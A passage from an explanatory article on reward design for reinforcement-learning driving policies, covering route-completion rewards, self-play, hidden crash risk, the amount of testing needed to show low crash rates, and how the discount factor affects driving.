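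Waiting can be more attractive than driving early in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stationary car earns 1 point per step at a red light and 0.25 at a green one, and that the light is red 90% of the time. Waiting then earns an average of 0.925 points per step with no risk. Driving perfectly earns 1 point per step, but a crash ends the episode. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, waiting has the higher value for any policy that crashes more often than about once every two minutes. With γ = 0.999, that threshold becomes once every 20 minutes. Looking further ahead makes this loophole more attractive because the reward for waiting never runs out.

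### A fixed total for each route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced this sum with the route-completion reward described earlier. Its full form is:

rₜ = RCₜ × (product of soft penalties) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 for a fault such as speeding, and equals 1 when the car does not commit that fault. If the car completes 0.1% of the route in a step while speeding, and the speeding factor is 0.5, it earns 0.05 points. Running a red light or colliding ends the episode and sets T to 1. Otherwise T is 0.

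A car can earn at most 100 points on a route, however long it takes, and it cannot earn points for the same stretch of road twice. Waiting at a traffic light earns nothing and postpones the remaining reward. At γ = 0.99, a needless wait of ten seconds reduces the value of the rest of the route by 63%. Because the reward is multiplied by the penalties, a stationary car also cannot collect points for comfort or good lane position, as it can when the designer adds those terms.

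The reward used by Jaeger and colleagues has no term for arriving sooner. They rely on the discount factor γ to encourage speed, so in their system γ is part of the goal as well as an aid to learning. Without discounting, a car that completed the route in an hour could earn as much as one that took two minutes, apart from any penalties for driving too slowly.

Discounting also makes saving time very valuable. On the 1 km training route described earlier, a car halfway along has about 10 points of discounted reward ahead of it and would lose about 11 in an immediate crash. Waiting one second reduces its discounted reward by about 1 point. A policy that maximises this return would therefore accept an immediate crash risk of almost 9% to avoid the wait. The reward also fails the parked-car test, because a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0. A fixed total stops a policy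 from gaining reward by waiting, but does not by itself make the policy cautious.

Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with both rewards and tested them on CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded steps the algorithm uses for one network update. Each result is the average of five training runs.

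| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's dense reward | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion with penalties | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the policies with the dense reward got stuck standing still on many routes, where they earned the position and heading rewards but little for speed. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but not to steer. Jaeger and colleagues offer one explanation, which they did not test directly: larger mini-batches average out the random variation that otherwise helps a policy escape this kind of behavior.

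Large mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. With 300 million samples and a mini-batch of 16,384, the route-completion policy, called CaRL, reached a driving score of 64. The matching version with 10 million samples scored 31. The improvement from 38 to 64 can't be attributed to scale alone, because the final system also has a wider view of the road and other changes.

A rule-based planner that receives extra information about the test scenarios scored 73. CaRL drove faster than this planner, averaging 16.4 km/h against 12.5, but had twice as many collisions with vehicles on the benchmark's measure (0.36 against 0.18). The planner's extra information may account for part of the difference.

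### The case for dense rewards

CaRL also receives its progress reward at every step, so these results do not show that frequent feedback is harmful. Jaeger and colleagues mainly removed guidance from hand-written rules about the right speed, position and heading. This guidance helps a policy learn which actions led to a good result. It added 13 points at the smaller mini-batch size, so a research group with little computing power may be better off using it.

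The learning algorithm may matter too. CaRL uses PPO, which learns from sums of rewards over many steps, so an action can get credit for progress that comes later. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that CaRL's reward would be harder to learn from with algorithms that rely mainly on bootstrapping from one step to the next, but they did not test any.

They also found a case where adding reward terms together worked better. nuPlan is a simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic, and its score adds up progress, time to collision, speed and comfort. When they used the same proportions in the reward and doubled the training data to a billion samples, CaRL's score rose from 90.6 to 93.1 out of 100 in traffic that reacts to the car. The comparison does not separate the effect of the new reward from that of the extra data. The simulation starts the car at the human driver's speed, so the policy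 cannot learn to stay still from the start. The policy can do this in CARLA, and in early experiments there, the same kind of reward made driving worse.

### Varying the weights in self-play

Another way to deal with uncertain weights is to train with many different ones. In self-play, copies of one policy control all or most of the vehicles in a simulation, so the traffic improves along with the policy. GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), gives these vehicles different reward weights and includes those weights in the network's input. One network learns many driving styles, and an engineer chooses the weights for the real task afterwards.

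Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report that GIGAFLOW drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in traffic made up of copies of itself. It had driving scores between 92 and 99 on three CARLA benchmarks. One of these is an older version of the benchmark that CaRL used, with slower traffic, so GIGAFLOW's score on it can't be compared with CaRL's. These results are strong evidence that a reward with many terms can produce good driving. However, Jaeger and colleagues put GIGAFLOW's training at a trillion samples, a thousand times as many as their best nuPlan policy needed for a similar score. The total computing effort was similar because GIGAFLOW's simulator was faster.

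Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Each vehicle earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle with C = 1 loses 2 points, which is as much as it earns from eight waypoints. A vehicle with C = 0.1 loses only 0.2 points, less than it earns at the next waypoint. It can also keep driving, because a collision ends the episode only when C is at least 0.5. Some of the traffic is therefore deliberately reckless. For testing, the researchers set all the penalty weights to their maximum.

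Even so, the driving scores were only 17 to 30. Of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, about 84% happened because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently. In the other 16%, the policy used a loophole in the simulator's rule. The simulator penalises a vehicle for crossing a red stop line, but the line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so the policy drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues do not know why GIGAFLOW committed very few red-light violations with a rule they believe is very similar.

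The policy violated stop-sign rules because its reward included no penalty for failing to stop. The researchers omitted this penalty because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the policy had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned from the collision penalty to yield in most cases where yielding mattered, but not to follow the legal rule.

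The reward was one cause of the low scores, but the networks were also about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had not trained on CARLA's maps. One of the two networks had roughly as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as GIGAFLOW, so a low score did not necessarily mean frequent crashes.

### Traffic that drives differently

A policy trained against copies of itself may depend on how those copies behave. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested this in 1,000 dense, interactive traffic scenes. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane keeping. The self-play policy in the table had a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

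| Planner | In self-play traffic | In rule-based traffic | In replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Model that imitates human drivers | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that policies trained by self-play under standard reward functions overfit to their training opponents. The self-play policy scores 35% lower in replayed human traffic than in self-play traffic, but the rule-based planner, which had no training opponents, also scores 29% lower. Much of the drop may therefore occur because the replayed traffic, which does not react to the car, is harder. Only the imitation model does better in human traffic than in self-play traffic, which suggests that familiarity with the traffic also matters.

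A more complex reward with ten randomised weights produced cautious, normal and aggressive drivers for the same benchmark. The researchers apply their conclusion to standard rewards in general, but these scores include the policy with the complex reward only as traffic, so they do not show whether it would cope better with unfamiliar drivers. The self-play policy with the simple reward was still the best of the three planners in all three kinds of traffic, though the rule-based planner did better on a separate set of randomly chosen scenes.

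Human driving data can supply some of what a simple reward leaves out. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, which they point out does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. If a parked car scores 0, this reward also makes driving worthwhile up to a crash risk of 50%. Yet their self-play policy caused collisions in only 2.1% of tests in replayed human traffic, because avoiding a crash still raised its return.

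Cornelisse and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate human drivers and penalized the self-play policy whenever its choices differed too much from the network's. With only 30 minutes of human driving data, the rate of collisions the policy caused fell to 0.7%, but it left the road in 1.4% of tests, up from 0.6%. Three hours of data gave almost the same results.

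## How can risk build up before any crash or penalty appears?

Most of the rewards described so far reflect danger only on impact. Until then, a car can earn full reward for its progress while a crash becomes more likely or even certain. A hidden risk is an increased chance of a later crash that does not yet appear in either the reward or the test score. It can arise within seconds, when a car passes the last point where braking would have helped, or over months, when a car takes the same small risk thousands of times.

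### The last moment to brake

The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one in which the vehicle will eventually collide, whatever it does. Whether a state qualifies depends on how the vehicle can move and on the obstacles, fixed or moving.

Suppose a lorry has broken down on the motorway, and traffic on both sides leaves no room to steer round it. A car approaches at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 m/s². Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, gives the formulas for a vehicle with speed v and maximum braking a:

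stopping time = v / a = 30 / 6 = 5 s

stopping distance = v² / 2a = 900 / 12 = 75 m

Once the gap falls below 75 metres, a crash is inevitable, but the car has not hit anything yet and a reward for speed stays just as high.

A two-second plan at constant speed covers 60 metres. When the car is 70 metres from the lorry, this plan ends 10 metres short of it, without a collision. When the lorry comes within the plan's range, at 60 metres, even full braking leads to an impact at about 13 metres per second (48 km/h). A planner that also considers braking can react even later. Two seconds of full braking cover 48 metres, so at any greater distance the planner can still find a two-second plan without a collision. If it brakes only when no other two-second plan avoids a collision, the car hits the lorry at 18 metres per second (65 km/h).

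Fraichard notes that in a static scene a horizon equal to the stopping time is enough. A five-second plan gives the car time to stop, and once stopped it cannot hit a stationary lorry. The required horizon grows with speed. At 15 metres per second the car stops in 2.5 seconds and 19 metres, so a two-second plan at constant speed, which covers 30 metres, reaches the lorry while the car can still stop. The same planner can therefore pass every test in town and fail on a motorway. *The region of inevitable collision* states that the region is about the same as the obstacle at low speeds but grows dramatically as speed increases.

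Fraichard argues that no finite horizon can guarantee safety among moving objects, because a collision may always lie beyond it. No driving system can provide that guarantee, since nobody can predict traffic indefinitely. Whether a crash is inevitable also depends on what other drivers do. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 10 metres behind a lorry travelling at 25. If the lorry keeps its speed, the car could still avoid a crash by braking when the gap is about 2 metres. But if the lorry brakes as hard as the car can, the car needs a gap of 23 metres, even with an instant reaction, so at 10 metres it is relying on the lorry driver not to brake hard.

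Other people's caution can make a driving policy look safer in tests than it is. Fraichard reviewed three museum tour-guide robots, Minerva, Rhino and Robox, which had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems even though their collision avoidance treated moving people as stationary. He conjectured, but did not test, that the people had avoided the robots. Similarly, a driving policy that cuts in too closely can have a clean record in a simulator where the other cars always brake for it.

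### Small risks that add up

Hidden risk can also build up without any single dangerous moment. Suppose each lane change has a probability p of ending in a crash. The chance of getting through one change safely is 1 − p. If the changes are independent, the chance of getting through N of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

chance of at least one crash = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When N × p is small, this is roughly N × p.

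Suppose each lane change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash (an invented figure). Over 15,000 km, a car that changes lanes once per kilometre makes 15,000 lane changes and has about a 14% chance of crashing. A car that averages 0.3 lane changes per kilometre is no safer in each one, but it makes only 4,500 of them, so its chance of crashing is about 4%.

Training that maximises return will not discourage the extra changes if each one gains time. In the overtaking example at γ = 0.99, a crash risk of 1 in 100,000 reduces the expected return by only 0.002 points, while the gain is 0.98. Expected return adds up these small losses correctly, so the policy is acting correctly by the standard of its reward. If people consider a 14% chance of a crash unacceptable, the reward gives too little weight to crashes or too much to small gains in time.

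### How many manoeuvres a test needs

A test of 100 one-kilometre episodes would almost certainly miss this difference. The car with one change per kilometre would make about 100 changes and have a 99.9% chance of finishing without a crash. That chance would still be 99% if the risk per change were ten times higher, and 90% if it were a hundred times higher.

Such a test would probably miss the broken-down lorry too. If a car meets a stationary obstacle at full speed once every 10,000 km, 100 km of testing has about a 1% chance of including such an encounter. An episode may also end in the few seconds between the last chance to brake and the impact, and would then count as a safe drive.

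How many crash-free changes would show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below p? If the risk were exactly p, a run of n changes without a crash would have a probability of (1 − p)^n. The run has to be long enough for this probability to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing that the crash risk is below 1 in 100,000 per lane change takes about 300,000 crash-free changes. That means about 300,000 km of driving at one change per kilometre, or a million at 0.3 per kilometre, so a car that changes lanes less often needs a longer test. A test of 100 crash-free changes shows only that the risk is below about 3% per change.

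Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to deaths on American roads, where the human rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To demonstrate a rate no higher than this with 95% confidence, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

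These figures are lower bounds because they assume no failures. If one crash happens during the lane-change test, the same confidence requires about 474,000 lane changes instead of 300,000. Estimating the risk to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, requires about 96 crashes by Kalra and Paddock's method, or nearly ten million lane changes at this risk.

Simulation makes it practical to run 300,000 lane changes. At ten seconds each, they take about 830 hours of simulated driving, roughly a tenth of the experience Jaeger and colleagues used to train CaRL. The result then applies only to the simulated traffic.

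### What independence assumes

The calculations assume that lane changes are independent and all have the same crash probability. Neither assumption is quite true of driving. Suppose all the risk comes from heavy rain, which affects 1% of lane changes, and each lane change in the rain has a crash probability of 1 in 1,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but 300,000 lane changes in dry weather would produce no crashes and no evidence about the risk in rain.

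Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, discuss why failures may come in clusters. A sudden change in driving conditions can make a run of consecutive mistakes very likely. An initial failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make further failures more likely. They describe failures with two probabilities, one for a failure on any given run and one for a failure immediately after another failure. The two probabilities are equal if failures are independent.

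Suppose the overall crash rate in a fleet's test record is again 1 in 100,000 lane changes, but after each crash the next recorded lane change has a 50% chance of also ending in a crash, perhaps because several cars drive into the same fog. Crashes then come in clusters of two on average, so there are half as many clusters as crashes. The chance of seeing no crashes in 300,000 lane changes rises from 5% to 22%, and reaching the same confidence as before takes about 600,000 crash-free changes.

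*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an earlier study of how to assess autonomous vehicles, assumed that outcomes on successive miles are independent and left correlation to future work. Salako and Zhao found that this assumption does not always make safety claims too optimistic, and that a test without failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with a few. This may be because a long run without failures can mean either that the system is reliable or only that good and bad outcomes both come in long runs. Isolated failures are evidence against the second explanation.

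### Why a collision penalty teaches slowly

Like a tester, a policy in training has to learn which of its actions are dangerous from crashes that rarely happen. Suppose it can change lanes into a short gap, with a crash risk of 1 in 10,000, or wait for a long gap, with a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the only safety term is a collision penalty, both choices earn a safety reward of zero at least 9,999 times out of 10,000, while taking the short gap always earns a reward for the time saved.

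The difference in risk does affect the average return, but detecting it takes a lot of experience. The policy would need about 54,000 changes of each kind before the difference in average penalty reached twice its standard error. A larger penalty does not reduce this number, because it increases the difference and the random variation by the same factor, but it does make the difference larger relative to the reward for saving time. Discounting weakens the signal further when the crash comes well after the decision. As the policy improves, it also has fewer crashes to learn from.

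Thomas and colleagues point out that algorithms without a predictive model must encounter some safety violations before they learn to avoid them. Their own algorithm learns a model of how the system moves and uses it to predict the next few steps, including crashes that have not happened. The engineer specifies which states count as violations, and the algorithm identifies the earlier states that lead to them. In tests on simulated walking and running robots, not cars, the algorithm had fewer violations than the alternatives and earned competitive rewards. Predicting ten steps ahead worked slightly better than five, but predicting more steps would not necessarily help, because each prediction builds on the previous one and the errors accumulate.

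Enough experience can also make up for rare crashes, as GIGAFLOW's trillion samples of self-play did.

### A price for risk at every step

Another solution is to penalise dangerous situations as well as crashes, so that the policy receives a safety signal at every step. The most common measures are time to collision (TTC) and headway. TTC is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. Headway is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the car's own speed. When the car is 40 metres behind the lorry and closing at 5 metres per second, the TTC is 8 seconds and the headway is 1.3 seconds. At 10 metres, these fall to 2 seconds and 0.3 seconds. The penalty increases as these values fall, so the policy is penalised for getting too close long before an impact.

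A risk field is a more elaborate measure that assigns a danger value to each point on the road. Danger is usually highest close to other vehicles, and the high-danger area stretches along their direction of travel. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists four weaknesses of simpler measures such as TTC that risk fields can address: they assume that vehicles keep their current motion, concentrate on rear-end collisions, underestimate danger that comes from several directions, and depend heavily on the chosen threshold. The paper's own field also includes the predicted paths of other vehicles, which many earlier fields ignored.

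In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) built a field of this kind into a reward and trained a policy with it. They argue that penalizing only collisions leaves out the risk of the actions that lead up to them. A collision, leaving the road or reaching the goal ends the episode and sets the reward for that step. The penalty is between 25 and 50 points for a collision, depending on speed, and 50 for leaving the road. At every other step the reward is a weighted sum in which progress and risk have the highest weights, driving style (speed and lane position) has a weight of 0.25, and comfort has a weight of about 0.06. Breaking a traffic rule also carries a penalty of 1.

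Half of the risk term depends on fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The other half depends on speed and follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework for setting minimum distances between vehicles. The framework assumes that the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s², while the car behind accelerates for another 0.3 seconds before braking at 4 m/s². If both are travelling at 6 m/s, the desired gap is 7.4 metres. The penalty falls from 1 at contact to almost nothing beyond the desired gap.

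For vehicles on crossing paths, the speed-dependent half uses time to collision (TTC) instead. The penalty is zero at 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. If several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

The policy received camera and lidar data and chose a target speed and a position in the lane. Abouelazm and colleagues trained it in CARLA at seven intersections without traffic lights and tested it at three others. The top speed was 6 metres per second (22 km/h). The two baselines used simpler versions of the same reward, without the risk term. Traffic levels are percentages of the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles.

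| Traffic | Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| 50% | With style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | With style, comfort and risk | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 75% | Rules and progress | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% |
| 75% | With style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| 75% | With style, comfort and risk | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
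| 100% | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| 100% | With style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 100% | With style, comfort and risk | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The paper reports that its reward reduces collisions by 21% on average. That figure matches the average drop in percentage points from the version with style and comfort, which is a proportional drop of about 42%. However, the share of drives that left the road rose by almost 10 points on average, cancelling nearly half of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues call the increase at full density a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The risk term rewards the car for moving away from other vehicles, and sometimes the only free space is off the road.

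The improvement is large for a single added term, but the policy is still far from safe. In the densest traffic, it collided in more than a third of drives, at speeds no higher than 22 km/h. Neither baseline has a risk term, so the experiment does not show whether the field works better than a simple penalty based on TTC or headway.

### What a risk score can get wrong

A risk score is only a proxy for the chance of a crash. If a car follows a lorry at the same speed, the gap never closes, so the time to collision (TTC) is infinite and a TTC penalty is zero, even with a gap of 10 metres. But if both are travelling at 25 metres per second, the lorry brakes as hard as the car can and the car reacts after one second, the car needs a gap of 25 metres to avoid a crash. A headway term would penalise the short gap, but headway doesn't measure how fast the gap is closing.

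A policy can also reduce a proxy penalty without reducing the overall risk. If the penalty depends only on the TTC to the vehicle ahead in the same lane, a car closing in on the lorry can remove it at once by changing lanes, even if this forces the van behind to brake hard. The reward then encourages lane changes that transfer the danger to someone else. If the penalty instead accumulates while the car is beside the lorry, passing twice as fast halves the time spent there and can halve the total penalty.

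Overlapping reward terms can count the same danger more than once. A short headway, for example, makes passengers uncomfortable and a crash more likely, so some designers include headway in the comfort term. Abouelazm and colleagues leave it out of their comfort term because their risk term already covers it. The two halves of that risk term still overlap somewhat, since a car very close to another violates both clearances. Double counting makes it hard to tell from the published weights how much weight safety really has.

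If the total penalty for being near other vehicles is too high, the car may become too timid to merge or cross an intersection. That did not happen in this experiment. Hardly any drives ran out of time, and adding the risk term to the style and comfort terms reduced the average speed in the densest traffic only from 2.91 to 2.78 metres per second. With half the traffic, the car drove slightly faster than it did without the risk term. This result depends on the weights, though, and a weight that works at 22 km/h may not suit a motorway.

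The potential-based shaping described earlier would avoid these distortions. If the potential Φ is lower in dangerous states, the car loses points when it enters a short gap and gets them back, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. This can help the policy learn sooner which situations lead to crashes. But shaping adds no net penalty for a risky manoeuvre that ends well, so it cannot make up for a collision penalty that is too small.

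TTC is also undefined for road users hidden from the car's sensors, which matters most near parked vans and large lorries. In a simulator, the reward code can still calculate it because the simulator records everyone's position. But a car that speeds past an empty blind spot then receives no penalty, so the policy has to learn the danger from the occasions when somebody was there.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) models risk as a field that accounts for road users who may be hidden from view. The field adds risk behind large vehicles, spreads it out, carries it along with the traffic and removes it when the view clears. In synthetic scenarios, blocked views increased near-collisions by 1.4% with this field, compared with 3.5% to 9.3% with five other fields. In recorded human driving, 89% of lane changes led to a place where the field gave a lower risk value, but this is weaker evidence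 because people often change lanes to go faster rather than to be safer. Wang and colleagues did not train a driving policy with DRIFT, so its value as a reward is still unknown.

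## Does a longer horizon make a driving policy safer in experiments?

Very few published experiments test this directly. A clean test would involve training the same policy several times, changing only γ, and counting the crashes. Most driving papers use a single value of γ. The clearest recent comparison covers horizons of 2.5 to 5 seconds and reports an overall driving score, not a crash rate. The middle horizon scored best, by a small margin.

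### Three discount factors on one benchmark

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to steer and accelerate a car in nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic. Each training scenario lasted 15 seconds, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The policy made one decision per second. They tested it on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenarios, in the version where surrounding vehicles react to the car.

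| γ | Effective horizon | Val14 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 s | 85.08 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 s | 86.51 |
| 0.8 | 5 s | 84.48 |

Scores improved as the horizon lengthened to about three seconds, then got worse. But the paper gives one score for each γ and doesn't report how much scores varied across training runs, so the differences of 1.4 and 2.0 points could be largely chance. On InterPlan, a harder benchmark with 335 scenarios, the paper gives DriveMLP's score with a margin of 2.7 points either way, which is larger than either difference.

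Canevaro and colleagues also varied the mini-batch size and the penalty for ending an episode early. The alternatives scored between 82.5 and 85.6, below the 86.51 they got with their chosen settings. Careful tuning would produce this pattern, but so would one lucky training run, because all these comparisons use the same base score.

The overall score also can't show whether a change in γ made the car crash more. According to Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan averages time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort with weights of 5:5:4:2, then multiplies the result by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and getting stuck. If a collision reduces a scenario's score to zero, the drop from γ = 0.7 to γ = 0.8 could come from extra collisions in about 2.3% of scenarios, or just as easily from uncomfortable driving in about one more scenario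 in six, with no extra collisions.

Training this policy in a simulator affected its score far more than whether the horizon was three seconds or five. When Canevaro and colleagues instead trained the same network to copy the human's action at each recorded moment, without training on the results of its own driving, it scored only 32.36, which was 54 points lower. Other planners trained by imitation scored up to 83.31, so the gap is partly specific to this network and its inputs.

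### Changing how often the policy decides

In a second experiment, which may have changed the horizon, Canevaro and colleagues trained the policy with one decision every two seconds, every second or every half second. They do not say whether they adjusted γ to match, so the table shows both possibilities.

| Decisions per second | Horizon if γ stays at 0.7 | γ that keeps the same discount per second | Val14 score |
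|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 s | 0.49 | 77.61 |
| 1 | 3.3 s | 0.70 | 86.51 |
| 2 | 1.7 s | 0.84 | 82.28 |

These differences are larger, and if γ stayed at 0.7, a horizon of about three seconds again performed best. But the decision rate also affects how quickly the car can respond and how easily it learns. With one decision every two seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres before it can correct a mistake. With two decisions per second, a 15-second scenario contains 30 decisions, which makes it harder to tell which of them led to a good result. Successive situations are also more alike, so each batch of training data is less varied.

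Canevaro and colleagues attribute the result to two effects of the decision rate. The policy makes ten decisions per second in tests, so training at a higher rate matches the test more closely, while training at a lower rate gives more varied experience and makes learning easier. The experiment is therefore better evidence about decision rates than about horizons.

### Foresight inside the reward

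A three-second horizon seems short for a car that may need five seconds to stop. One possible explanation is that DriveMLP's reward already contains a human driver's foresight, but the paper does not test this. Canevaro and colleagues say only that the horizon is similar to that of other planners.

Their reward measures how closely the car follows a recorded human drive:

reward = 0.7 × e^(−d/3) + 0.3 × e^(−Δv/4)

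Here d is the distance between the car and the human's recorded position, divided by the distance the human covered in the last step. Δv is the difference in speed in metres per second. Perfect imitation earns 1 per step. The episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or deviates greatly from the human's speed.

Suppose a human driver travelling at 30 m/s sees the broken-down lorry 150 metres ahead and brakes gently at 3 m/s², stopping just in time. The policy keeps going at 30 m/s. If the simulator calculates the reward once per second, the policy earns 0.83 after one second and 0.71 after two. It can still avoid a crash then, because braking at 6 m/s² is enough if it begins within 2.5 seconds. With a reward for speed alone, the policy would lose nothing until it hit the lorry at five seconds, and at γ = 0.7 the crash would count, from the starting point, for only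 17% of its full weight.

So the human's decision to brake early turns a distant danger into an immediate loss of reward. A short horizon may be enough because the policy only has to learn which situations made the human slow down, not work out for itself that the lorry matters.

The replayed traffic may also limit what a policy can learn from a longer horizon. If the car cuts in front of a van during training, the van does not brake and the drivers behind it do not react, so the policy cannot learn about such reactions, however close γ is to 1.

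The policy evidently lacks some of the human's foresight. The paper's examples of failures include braking late for obstacles, side collisions and waiting too long to enter an intersection. A better test of the explanation would compare values of γ again, this time using a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions. If the explanation is right, the best horizon should be longer with that reward.

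### Systems that reward progress

CaRL is rewarded for completing a route, without human examples, so it has to learn the value of braking early from its own returns. In CARLA, it used γ = 0.99 with steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives a horizon of 10 seconds. On Val14 with reactive traffic, it scored 90.6, about four points higher than DriveMLP.

Comparing CaRL with DriveMLP doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. CaRL trained on 500 million samples and DriveMLP on 100 million, and half of CaRL's training scenarios had traffic that reacted to the car. The networks and rewards also differed. Jaeger and colleagues compared different rewards, mini-batch sizes, numbers of training passes and network designs, but they list the same discount factor, γ = 0.99, for both CaRL and the older Roach policy.

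GIGAFLOW, the self-play system with randomised reward weights, uses a time step of 0.3 seconds, so a given γ reaches three times as far in seconds as it does in CaRL. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) reports that GIGAFLOW's designers chose this step with the help of an automated search in a simplified version of the simulator.

The paper also describes how discounting can lead a policy to run red lights. Waiting postpones all later rewards, which lowers their discounted value, so a policy may run the light and accept the penalty. With a horizon of 10 seconds, a 10-second wait reduces the value of the rest of the drive by 63%, and a one-minute wait reduces it by 99.8%. If the penalty for running the light equals 80% of that value, the policy stops for the short light and runs the long one. With a horizon of 100 seconds, the one-minute wait reduces that value by only 45%, so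 the policy stops for both.

GIGAFLOW's designers avoided the problem without relying on a longer horizon. They limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, so a policy with a high penalty for crossing the stop line never gained by running a red light. They report that the trained policies also wait at the much longer lights that occasionally appear in benchmarks. The reward also included a small penalty for each time step, which encouraged progress much as discounting does. They switched this penalty off while the car was stationary, which made the policy more willing to wait.

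Two earlier papers report their discount factors, but neither shows how the horizon affects the risk of a crash many seconds later. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) found that a γ of 0.9 worked best for following a lane in simulation, a task where steering mistakes soon take the car out of its lane. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists γ = 0.99 with steps of 0.1 seconds, the same values as CaRL.

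### Why long horizons are hard to learn

A longer horizon can give a policy a better goal and still produce a worse policy, because the goal is harder to learn. Part of the difficulty is noise. Suppose each step's reward varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the discounted return is then

σ² × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ² / (1 − γ²)

Errors in the value function also grow with the horizon, because bootstrapping carries them from one estimate to the next. If each update adds an error of ε, that error contributes γε to the next estimate, γ²ε to the one after that, and so on. In the worst case, where all the errors have the same sign, they add up to ε/(1 − γ).

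| γ | Standard deviation of the return | Largest accumulated value error | Value of an open road | Gain from overtaking as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4σ | 3.3ε | 3.3 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 7.1σ | 100ε | 100 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 22σ | 1,000ε | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The last two columns use the overtaking example, where an open road gives a reward of 1 per second and overtaking adds 0.2 per second for five seconds. At γ = 0.999, the network must distinguish values that differ by one part in a thousand. Subtracting the average reward, as Honda and colleagues did with their racing car, helps because it removes most of the large value common to both choices.

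Noisier returns require more training data. The variance of the return is about 26 times as high at γ = 0.99 as at 0.7, but the gain from overtaking also counts for more, so detecting it takes only about eight times as many drives. Real traffic may require more drives than this calculation suggests, because a traffic jam can lower the reward for many steps in a row.

The learning algorithm also has to determine which actions caused a later reward, a problem known as credit assignment. If the policy makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, it makes 100 decisions between pulling out and a crash ten seconds later. A policy that chooses whole manoeuvres instead of individual steering movements makes fewer decisions in that time.

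CaRL and DriveMLP both use PPO, which compares what happened after an action with what the value function predicted. It gives later differences less weight, multiplying by γ and a second factor, λ, at each step. In CaRL, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so an outcome directly affects the credit given to actions over about the previous 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds. In DriveMLP, γ = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, which reduces this to about 1.5 steps, or 1.5 seconds.

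So although CaRL's horizon is three times as long, both policies learn directly from surprises over roughly the same length of time. CaRL has to learn about a crash five or ten seconds away mostly through its value function. Jaeger and colleagues tried to improve this function by giving it information that the policy does not receive, such as the remaining route length and the time left in the episode. The driving score changed from 42 to 41, well within the variation between training runs.

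### Better results from a shorter horizon

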